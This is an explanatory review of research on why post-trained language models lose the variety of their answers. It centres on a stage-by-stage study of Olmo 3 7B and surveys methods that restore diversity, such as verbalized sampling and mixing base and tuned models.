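Repeated sampling helps only if the samples differ, and tuned models tend to repeat themselves. Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, which lets researchers find out which stage causes the repetition. A 2026 study of the 7-billion-parameter version gives the most detailed account so far. In the two lines of training that included supervised tuning, the models lost about two thirds of the base model's variety in meaning, and the stage at which they lost it depended on the training data.

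### Three stages under suspicion

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made one of the first careful comparisons. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised tuning and then by RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model used one style whatever the input. But RLHF also improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which the training had not covered. On a separate test with multi-step instructions unlike the training data, the RLHF model's answers lost much less quality than the supervised model's.

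Kirk's team also tried a method without reinforcement learning, which takes 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across different posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's usual output, so selecting by reward was not enough to produce the uniform style. But the team did not include the base model in the experiment, so they could not tell what supervised tuning had already removed. They found no meaningful difference in variety between their instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

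O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished the variety of a model's next-token predictions from that of its finished answers, and found that supervised tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to supervised tuning, during which pass@k fell and did not recover with later reinforcement learning. Peeperkorn and colleagues, who studied story writing, found the steepest drop in variety at DPO. These studies used different models, tasks and data, so each finding could be correct for its own case.

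### One base model, three lines of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of post-training from the same base model.

| | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million solutions with written reasoning, from two teacher models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) | About 200,000 pairs | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |
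| Instruct | Starts from Think's supervised model, then 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | About 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Six separate runs, each starting from the base model |

Each of the six RL-Zero runs rewarded mathematics, code, following instructions, or a general mixture. Two of them were longer runs from a later release, Olmo 3.1.

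Karouzos and colleagues tested all 13 models, including the base, on 15 tasks, among them writing summaries, programs and stories, solving mathematics problems, and answering questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, the team deleted the written reasoning and compared only the final answers, so the results don't show whether the models used different reasoning to reach them.

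### Measures of variety

The team measured how much answers differed in their wording, their meaning and the claims they made. For wording, they counted the distinct runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers and divided by the number expected if the tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The division keeps long answers from looking repetitive just because they are long.

For meaning, a separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The variety of a set of answers is

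D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. If all the answers mean the same, D is 0, and if every pair is unrelated, it is about 1.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to measure the effective number of different answers. It is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines divided by the number of answers. Suppose 12 of 16 answers share one meaning and the other four share an unrelated one. The eigenvalues are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the Vendi score is 1.75, while D is 0.4 because 48 of the 120 pairs differ. An even split would give a Vendi score of 2. Both measures come from the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not extra evidence.

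A classifier compares the claims in two answers by predicting whether sentences from one imply or contradict sentences from the other. The pair scores 0 if the answers imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and up to 2 if they contradict each other.

On average, D fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a finished model contained fewer than two distinct meanings. Variety of wording mostly held steady or rose. In story writing, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

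Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that tuned models say the same things in many different words. Part of the result may instead come from repetition in the base model's stories. A base model that writes one sentence over and over gets a low wording score even if no two of its stories are alike. The base model's wording score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when the team switched to the model's recommended sampling settings, with a temperature of 1, which is consistent with some of the earlier stories having been stuck in repetition.

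### The loss at each stage

The table shows how much each stage changed D, as a percentage of the base model's D, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct measures the change from the base model, but Instruct's supervised stage began from Think's supervised model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Further training, on answers from more sources, raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. So supervised tuning can raise the variety of a model's answers as well as lower it.

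DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct, more than a third of what was left, but only about a tenth of what was left in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's answers were already so alike that the model barely distinguished the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one, which left DPO little to change.

The changes behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will do, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, DPO added 21%, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Researchers who used only one of these tasks would have attributed the loss of variety to different stages depending on the task, which is roughly what happened in the earlier literature.

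RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence that training can preserve variety, because most of those runs changed the model rather little. The base model got 56% of the GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 50% to 61% for the six RL-Zero models, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On ordinary open-ended requests, three of the six RL-Zero models also lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety.

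The longer code run did make a large gain, solving 66.5% of HumanEval's programming problems on the first attempt, far more than the base model did. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues also propose that narrow rewards reduce variety more than loose ones, because the instruction-following run kept 99% of the base model's variety and the shorter code run only 88%. The longer code run is evidence against this, because it used the same kind of reward as the shorter one but kept more variety on all eight tasks outside code and reasoning.

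It is unknown how far the results extend beyond Olmo 3. All 13 models have 7 billion parameters and belong to one family. The base model had already been through midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text, so the results don't include any variety lost during that phase. The temperature of 0.6 is lower than the base model's recommended setting and reduced its D by 11%, so the losses in the table are probably a little too small. The team measured this effect only for the base model. Think and Instruct differed in their data, but also in their starting point and in the presence of written reasoning. The comparison is consistent with the idea that the data determines the stage at which variety is lost, but nobody tested this by changing the data alone.

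### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some loss of variety is welcome, such as when a tuned model stops giving the various wrong answers that a base model gives to a sum. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also computed D from the correct answers only, on tasks where a program can check the result. These tasks include IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The last column below, calculated from the other four, shows how much of the fall in D remains when wrong answers are excluded.

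| | Base, all answers | Instruct, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, correct only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, nearly all the loss of diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike. Thousands of different texts can satisfy a word limit, but the tuned model kept writing similar ones. On MBPP, more than a third of the loss came from removing incorrect answers.

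These figures don't quite match the paper's text, which puts the real narrowing at 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake, since the paper's own scores imply that 38% is the share due to removing errors. HumanEval is the clearest case of variety lost by removing errors, but the base model's results there are shaky. One table shows it passing 1.6% of the problems on the first attempt, and another gives its accuracy as 18%. In either case, few problems contribute to its correct-only score, and they are probably easy ones that may have only one natural solution.

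Models whose correct answers are more varied also tend to gain more from voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, mostly because the Think model already made so few errors. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the popular misconception.

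*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) also argues for counting variety only among answers that are good enough to use. On its measure, preference-tuned models varied less in wording and sentence structure but more in meaning. This need not contradict the Olmo results, because a model can produce more ideas even when a typical pair of its answers is more alike. Suppose a base model writes two usable answers in 16 tries, and they differ, while a tuned model writes 16 usable answers that fall into four groups. The tuned model has produced four ideas and the base model two. How much variety a user loses from tuning therefore depends on how often the base model writes something usable.

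### Better stories that resemble each other

Stories have no correct answer that a program could check, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's. Think and Instruct each won more than 97% of their comparisons. Over the same training, the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for 16 stories on one prompt. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons.

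The judge compared stories in pairs, so its choices couldn't take into account how closely the winner resembled the 15 others written for the same prompt. It is also a tuned model, and may favour the style that tuning produces. West and Potts's human readers, by contrast, preferred a base model's poem on one topic in four. Some of the base model's stories may also have been looping, which would have made them easier to beat. Still, the 97% win rate suggests that most people who want one story should ask a tuned model, though an editor who wants sixteen for an anthology also needs them to differ from one another.

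Embeddings may miss some of the similarity between answers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines two features of stories that a reader would notice, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became more uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve variety. The proposed cause is that training picks up and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the feedback, much as it led OpenAI's early model to write about weddings because they scored well.

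Similar answers to questions about contested values are a more serious worry than dull stories. On PRISM, a collection of such questions, Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's variety. The two models differed slightly on the classifier for contradictions, where the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still disagreed with each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's leaned towards agreement. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether Think was offering several points of view or being inconsistent. They also can't tell from a falling average which views disappeared.

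### Switching off the reasoning

Perhaps the Think models' answers are alike because their chains of reasoning all reach the same conclusion. If so, skipping the reasoning should restore variety. The team tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer immediately.

They report that variety did not recover, which is true of 12 of the 15 tasks. The finished Think model's average D on those tasks was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. In their figures for the three summarisation tasks, however, D clearly rose. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353.

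Those summaries were also much worse. The share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5% for Reddit posts, and from 98% to 50% for one of the two news collections. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. The model had never trained on empty reasoning blocks, so some of the new variety in its summaries may be due to a malfunction. These losses make the method impractical as a remedy, but the result on the other 12 tasks is good evidence that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and isn't caused by writing out its reasoning.

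### Why answers become alike

Karouzos and colleagues favour the explanation that a model trained on the output of two similar teachers learns to write like them. The recovery in Instruct's supervised stage supports this. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) also supports it, finding that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several models preserved more of the range of a model's output.

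The advice to avoid learning from only one or two teachers may help less than it seems to. Instruct learned from more sources than Think but still ended with slightly less variety, because DPO removed much of the variety that the broader data had restored. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that better data may only postpone the loss. If training stops after supervised tuning, the choice of teachers could matter a great deal.

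Too much supervised tuning can also make reinforcement learning less effective. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, warn that the highest-scoring supervised checkpoint, where developers usually start reinforcement learning, can be the worst choice. As supervised tuning continues, the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. Under GRPO, the model learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, and near-identical attempts earn identical rewards. With groups of eight, if the model solves a problem less than 8.3% of the time, more than half the groups contain no success (0.917⁸ is 0.5), and the model learns nothing from them.

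**Small differences in reward.** When the KL penalty is weak, a slight difference in reward can become a large difference in probability, as in the worked example at the start. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore attributes mode collapse to the distribution that training aims for, rather than to a failure of the training itself.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead blame the direction in which training measures the model's distance from that ideal distribution. Suppose the ideal is an even split between two answers, and the model always gives the first. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises KL(π ‖ q), where π is the model and q the ideal, and in this case KL(π ‖ q) is only one bit. The reverse quantity, KL(q ‖ π), would be infinite, because the model gives no probability to the second answer.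 A model that can't match the ideal exactly will therefore tend to drop some of the good answers.

GX-Chen's team reply that changing the direction of the KL penalty is no cure by itself. In reinforcement learning, the direction also changes the distribution that training aims for, and with common settings that distribution has a single peak whichever direction one picks. Their own test changes the reward instead. Two good answers end up equally likely if the rarer one earns an extra

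β · log( π₀(common) / π₀(rare) )

where π₀ is the starting model. With starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, the bonus is only 0.05. They report that adding such bonuses made both language models and a model that designs molecules more varied with no loss of quality. This is decent evidence for their account, since they left the KL penalty in place and changed only what it was weighed against.

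Two results fit this explanation less well. When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty above their usual β of 0.05, the summaries became worse and also less varied. The formula for the ideal solution predicts that a stronger penalty preserves more variety, so their training must have ended some way from that solution. The second result is that Olmo's RL-Zero runs kept 93% of the base model's variety with no KL penalty, although *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats the penalty as the only thing that holds collapse back. Most likely, the runs were too short, or their rewards too loosely related to most of the 15 tasks, to come near the end point that the theory describes.

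The strength of the penalty used in practice has changed over time. According to Lambert's course slides, the first project to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target distance from the starting model and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. Developers now mostly use a small fixed β, or often no penalty when training with verifiable rewards.

A chat template is a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the tuned model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue that the template itself narrows the range of a model's answers. They gave models the same requests with the full template, with meaningless strings in place of the real markers, and with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". For news articles, they compared how much the results varied in length, number of sentences and share of content words.

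The idea matches what janus saw in 2022, when text-davinci-002's random numbers were spread evenly in a Python session but not in a chat. It is also compatible with the other two explanations, because training could store the narrow behaviour in the parameters and tie it to the markers that were present in every training example. The Olmo experiment doesn't test the idea, because an empty reasoning block leaves the rest of the chat format unchanged.

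### Sameness across companies

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that asking several companies' models is a poor way to get varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that the study found the same high degree of similarity in open-ended answers across a wide range of model families and sizes, and that answers from different companies' models also resembled each other.

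Olmo 3's training data suggests one way answers could become alike. The data includes output from models made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though Olmo 3's developers are independent of all three. Developers who train on the output of each other's models will pass on the patterns in it. Companies also hire people to judge answers and give them similar instructions, and those people may share a taste for familiar text. No one has tested either explanation directly yet.

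The effect may extend to people's own writing. Karouzos and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He, who found that people wrote less varied text with help from tuned models, and Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, who found that people had more similar ideas when they brainstormed with ChatGPT.

### Do tuned models convey more information?

Cheng, Tian and Xu objected in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (May 2026) that most studies of variety ignore the length of the answers. Tuned models usually write more. Suppose one model writes 20 tokens with an average uncertainty of 1 bit each, and another writes 100 tokens with half a bit each. The first is twice as varied per token, but the second has 50 bits of uncertainty over the whole answer and the first only 20, so the second has far more possible answers.

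Their measure, canopy entropy, adds up the model's uncertainty at every step until it stops. They prove that it equals H(N, Y | X), the joint entropy of the length N and the text Y given the prompt X. This entropy is the sum of the uncertainty about the answer's length and the uncertainty about what an answer of that length will say. The name comes from picturing all possible answers as a tree, with each finished answer as a leaf.

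Even on this measure, tuning generally reduced uncertainty, though the amount varied a lot with the task. The argument for better "information conveyance" rests on two correlations. The first is between the length of a model's answers to the same prompt and their uncertainty per token. In base models this correlation is often negative, meaning that longer answers are more predictable, as one would expect of a model that starts to repeat itself. Tuning mostly moved it in the positive direction. The second correlation is between uncertainty per token and variety of meaning. When Cheng and colleagues controlled for length, task, prompt and model family, they found that tuning nearly tripled its strength.

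The stronger correlation affects comparisons of base and tuned models by token entropy. If a bit of uncertainty corresponds to more variety of meaning after tuning than before, a large fall in entropy overstates how much variety a reader would lose. The stronger correlation doesn't mean that tuned models' answers differ more. If a base model's answers vary widely whether its tokens are certain or not, the correlation will be weak and the variety high. Nor does the result mean that tuned models' answers are more informative to users, because "information" here has its technical sense of unpredictability.

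The Olmo study measured meaning directly, which avoids that problem but not the one about length. Cheng and colleagues point out that an embedding represents a long answer with the same number of values as a short one and can blur the differences between long texts, which would make tuned models look more repetitive than they are. Karouzos and colleagues checked for an effect of length and found that tasks with answers of about the same length, such as GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had very different levels of variety. But this check compared different tasks, and ruling out length as part of the explanation would require comparing base and tuned answers of equal length to the same prompts.

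## Methods that restore variety to tuned models

Researchers have recovered some of the lost variety without retraining the model, either with prompts that ask for several answers at once or by letting the base model write part of the text. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without retraining, but the only inference-time change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Another option is to retrain the tuned model. All of these methods use more computing power, reduce quality, or both, and some need the base model's weights.

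Raising the temperature is simpler than any of these methods but often disappoints. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified case and concluded that temperature controls variety well only if the model was trained to cover the full range of good answers. Otherwise, raising it often fails to widen the range the model covers, and they recommend changing the training loss instead.

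### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward model learns something like

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where u is how useful the answer really is and π₀ is the base model's probability for it, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal RLHF solution gives

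q(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp( u(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, a positive α therefore acts like a lower temperature.

To test for this bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt in which both answers had the same correctness score. The answer that Llama 3.1 405B Base found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α = 0.57. In four other preference datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

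Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, since clear writing could be both more probable and more helpful. The effect is also easy to overstate, because the team estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per unit of the total. At β = 0.1, that gives a γ of about 1.06, which is like lowering the temperature to 0.95. Using 0.57 directly would give a γ of 6.7. People probably prefer familiar text, but these figures don't show that the preference causes most of the sameness.

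The remedy is a prompt that asks the model for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled at random from the full distribution. The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several. When the team asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures came close to how often each state's name appears in a large pretraining dataset, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o could state a distribution far better than it could follow one.

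Poems, stories and jokes produced with the method were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, measured by the distance between embeddings. A variant of the prompt limits responses to those below a chosen probability, and lowering this limit increased variety. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
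|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for an ordinary list produced nearly all of the gain. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favourable results for Verbalized Sampling on questions with many possible answers. When the prompt just asked GPT-4o for all the answers, its first 100 covered 92.8% of the possibilities, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of GPT-4o's gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed, since its coverage was only 76.3% when the plain request was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Asking for many answers at once therefore seems to help more than asking for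 probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues judged quality mainly with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one experiment needed no judge of either variety or quality. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems written one per request, but rose to 34.3% with problems written in lists and to 36.1% with problems written using Verbalized Sampling. The extra variety evidently made the problems more useful as training data.

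Their most direct evidence against the claim that only retraining can help comes from Tülu 3 70B. On the poem task, the base model's variety score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, two thirds of the base model's score. A different prompt therefore recovered most of the variety that seemed lost. A 7B model like those in the Olmo study might recover less, since the gains for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.5 to 2 times those for their smaller versions.

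Anyone with access to a chatbot can use the method, because it needs neither training nor the base model's weights. It makes replies longer and slower, and it lowers their quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models or when the prompt asks for too many answers at once.

### Averaging the two models' predictions

Another approach is to run the base model alongside the tuned one. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version conformative decoding. For each new token, the tuned model first computes its probabilities, and the program keeps the smallest set of tokens that together have at least 95% of the total. This step is called nucleus sampling. The program then gives each token v in that set a score,

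s(v) = γ log p_tuned(v) + (1 − γ) log p_base(v)

where γ, now a mixing weight, is 0.5 in their experiments. Finally it converts the scores back into probabilities and draws a token.

Suppose a story needs a name for its heroine. The tuned model gives Elara a probability of 0.90, Mara 0.08 and Ruth 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Elara and Mara cover 98% of the tuned model's probability, so the program discards Ruth, even though the base model rates it the most probable name. Nucleus sampling alone would choose Elara 92% of the time. Using the base model's probabilities as well lowers this to 77%. If the tuned model had given Elara 0.96, hers would have been the only name left, and the base model would have had no effect.

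The team tested five pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 53 story prompts from Reddit. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a story written by a person. The team found the steep drop in variety at DPO in two generations of OLMo. In those models, supervised tuning reduced variety less, and the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference.

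Conformative decoding made the stories for each prompt significantly more varied in four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in tuning. The gains were modest, as expected from the heroine example. When the team mixed the predictions before discarding unlikely tokens, variety rose more but the text was often poor.

Quality here means how closely the stories' embeddings resembled those of human stories, and no person judged the results. The paper says a higher γ would increase variety, but in its formula a higher γ gives more weight to the tuned model, which should reduce variety. This discrepancy makes no difference at γ = 0.5. The method needs the weights of both models and runs both for every token.

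### Choosing which model writes each word

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated text by alternating between a base model and its tuned version. To measure what each could contribute, they first sampled ten replies per prompt from Llama-3-8B and its tuned version, using open-ended requests from real conversations. A program sorted the replies by meaning, and a reward model scored them.

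| | Different meanings in ten replies | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

By these measures the base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned model, and the tuned model's quality was 5.95 times as high. The exact quality ratio means little because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, but the difference is still large. Many of the base model's varied replies were probably useless.

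BACo uses a rule to choose between the base model and the tuned model at each step. In the best version, if the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model generates it. Otherwise the choice depends on the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, several continuations are plausible, so the base model generates the next token. If it is above the threshold, the tuned model does. In reply to a request for a holiday destination, the base model might supply the place and the tuned model most of the sentence around it. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. The models switch only between words, so no word is split between them.

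The team tested BACo on short requests, dialogue and stories, using 11 measures of variety and two of quality. They report a joint improvement of 21.3% over the best earlier methods that need no retraining. The exact rule for choosing between the models may matter less than including a base model. On NoveltyBench, choosing at random scored 0.451 for the range of trade-offs between variety and quality it offered, close to the best rule's 0.474. A pair of tuned models under the same rule scored only 0.014. Random switching did worse on variety of meaning, scoring 0.409 against the best rule's 0.452.

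Four expert annotators found BACo's output more varied than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on the dialogue requests. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, although the reward model scored the two almost equally. The tuned model's reward here was 5.93, well below the 7.62 in the table. Different prompts could explain the gap, as could a high temperature, which would have made the tuned model easier to beat.

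BACo keeps two models in memory and requires the base model's weights. Replies sometimes end too early when the threshold is high. Wang and colleagues recommend using BACo with content filters because the extra variety can include harmful text.

They also compared BACo with two methods of sampling from the tuned Llama 3.1 70B alone. When BACo's quality matched that of the better method, 15% of its pairs of replies had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for that method and 5% for the other. This suggests that the base model adds variety that ordinary sampling from the tuned model doesn't produce. But it is weak evidence against Karouzos and colleagues' claim, because BACo uses a second set of weights that never went through the tuning. Their claim holds up reasonably well for repeated sampling with the same prompt, but the Tülu result shows that it is too strong when the prompt changes.

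### Teaching a tuned model to vary its answers

Running two models for every reply takes a lot of computation, so Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, used BACo to produce training data instead. They took 4,000 writing requests from the Tülu 3 dataset and generated three answers to each with BACo. They put special markers around passages that came from the base model or where the two models' probabilities were nearly equal, then trained the tuned model further on the marked text. The resulting model generates the markers itself, and they determine where it writes as the base model would.

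The base model is needed only to generate the training data, and it does not have to be the exact base of the model being trained. The team trained Qwen3 32B on text from the Qwen2.5 pair because Alibaba had not released its base version.

GPT-5 mini reduced each story to a graph of its characters, events and their order. The plot difference between two stories is the estimated number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph. For example, two stories with graphs of 20 and 15 elements that are six changes apart have a plot difference of 0.3. GPT-5 mini also graded coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on human preferences graded the writing from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

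| | Embedding distance | Plot difference | Coherence | Relevance | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned model | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| BACo | 0.255 | 0.374 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 5.73 |
| CrPO | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Trained on BACo's text, no markers | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Most of the added variety came from the training text, since the version without markers added nearly as much. The markers mainly improved the writing score. Having three different answers to each request may have helped. BACo did worse here than in its developers' tests, and its stories were less varied than the ordinary tuned model's when measured by embedding distance. Its results depend on the threshold, so testing one setting isn't enough to judge how well it works.

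Relevance fell by 0.6 points with CreativeInstruct, so the stories followed the request less closely, although the team says the method doesn't sacrifice quality. For Qwen3 32B, the writing score dropped from 7.39 to 6.32, with a fairly small gain in variety.

Three students compared sets of five stories and judged CreativeInstruct's more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons. They judged its stories more varied in 57.4% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant lead. They agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, so the team dropped those ratings.

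More varied attempts could also give reinforcement learning more to learn from. Sahu and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen3 8B, the ordinary one and a CreativeInstruct one, on mathematics problems. On AMC, competition problems from outside the training data, the ordinary version improved from 43.2% to 43.8% and the CreativeInstruct version from 42.8% to 47.8%. Both improved by 3.5 points on problems like those in training.

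### Rewarding variety directly

An ordinary reward model scores each answer on its own, so some preference methods add variety to the objective. One of them, creative preference optimization (CrPO), made Llama's plots much more varied than the ordinary tuned model's and slightly improved the writing score, but it had the lowest relevance of the five in the table above. A model trained with CrPO can generate text without a base model running beside it.

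*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) describes tests of another method, DARLING, which rewards both quality and difference from other answers to the same prompt. In one version, GPT-4o judged whether two answers differed in a way that mattered for the task. As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on requests from real conversations, its reward and its number of meaningfully different answers generally rose. DARLING usually kept at least as much variety as GRPO, and the task-specific judge usually helped further. This approach requires extra training and running the judge. Because the starting model was already tuned, the experiment doesn't show how much of the base model's variety DARLING restored.

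All the training methods in that study also increased variety on tasks with a well-specified answer, where variety is unwanted. Letting users adjust the amount of variety would avoid this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with explicit tokens that specify which of several modes the model should answer in. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the question set of the same name, also aims to let users increase a model's variety on demand.

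## Predicting what people write, think and choose

Some researchers use a language model in place of people, for instance to try out a questionnaire or to predict how players will behave in an experiment, so they want varied answers. A base model seems suited to this because it is pretrained to predict text by many different writers. Post-training trains it to write as one assistant, and in several tests tuned models have been worse than their base models at predicting what people write and choose. But tuned models often do better where most people agree, and both kinds are poor substitutes for a human population.

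### One model, many writers

An ideal predictor of text by many people would treat the writer as unknown and average over the possibilities:

p(next | text) = Σ_w p(w | text) · p(next | w, text)

where w is a kind of writer. Suppose a forum post about a new bus lane comes from a commuter with a probability of 60% and from a farmer with a probability of 40%, and that 90% of commuters support the lane but only 20% of farmers do. With no other clue, the model should expect support with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the post mentions lambing, the writer is almost certainly a farmer, and the figure should fall towards 0.20. A real model need not contain a list of writers, but the next-token loss rewards it for behaving as if it did.

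In chat training, nearly every reply comes from the same helpful assistant, so the sum over possible writers shrinks to one term. A tuned model could still predict other writers when the text is clearly not a chat, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so as well as it did before tuning.

### Ordinary text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with preference-trained versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chatbots. The preference-trained models were consistently worse at predicting the text, as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. They were worse even on the chatbot conversations, which resemble their own training data.

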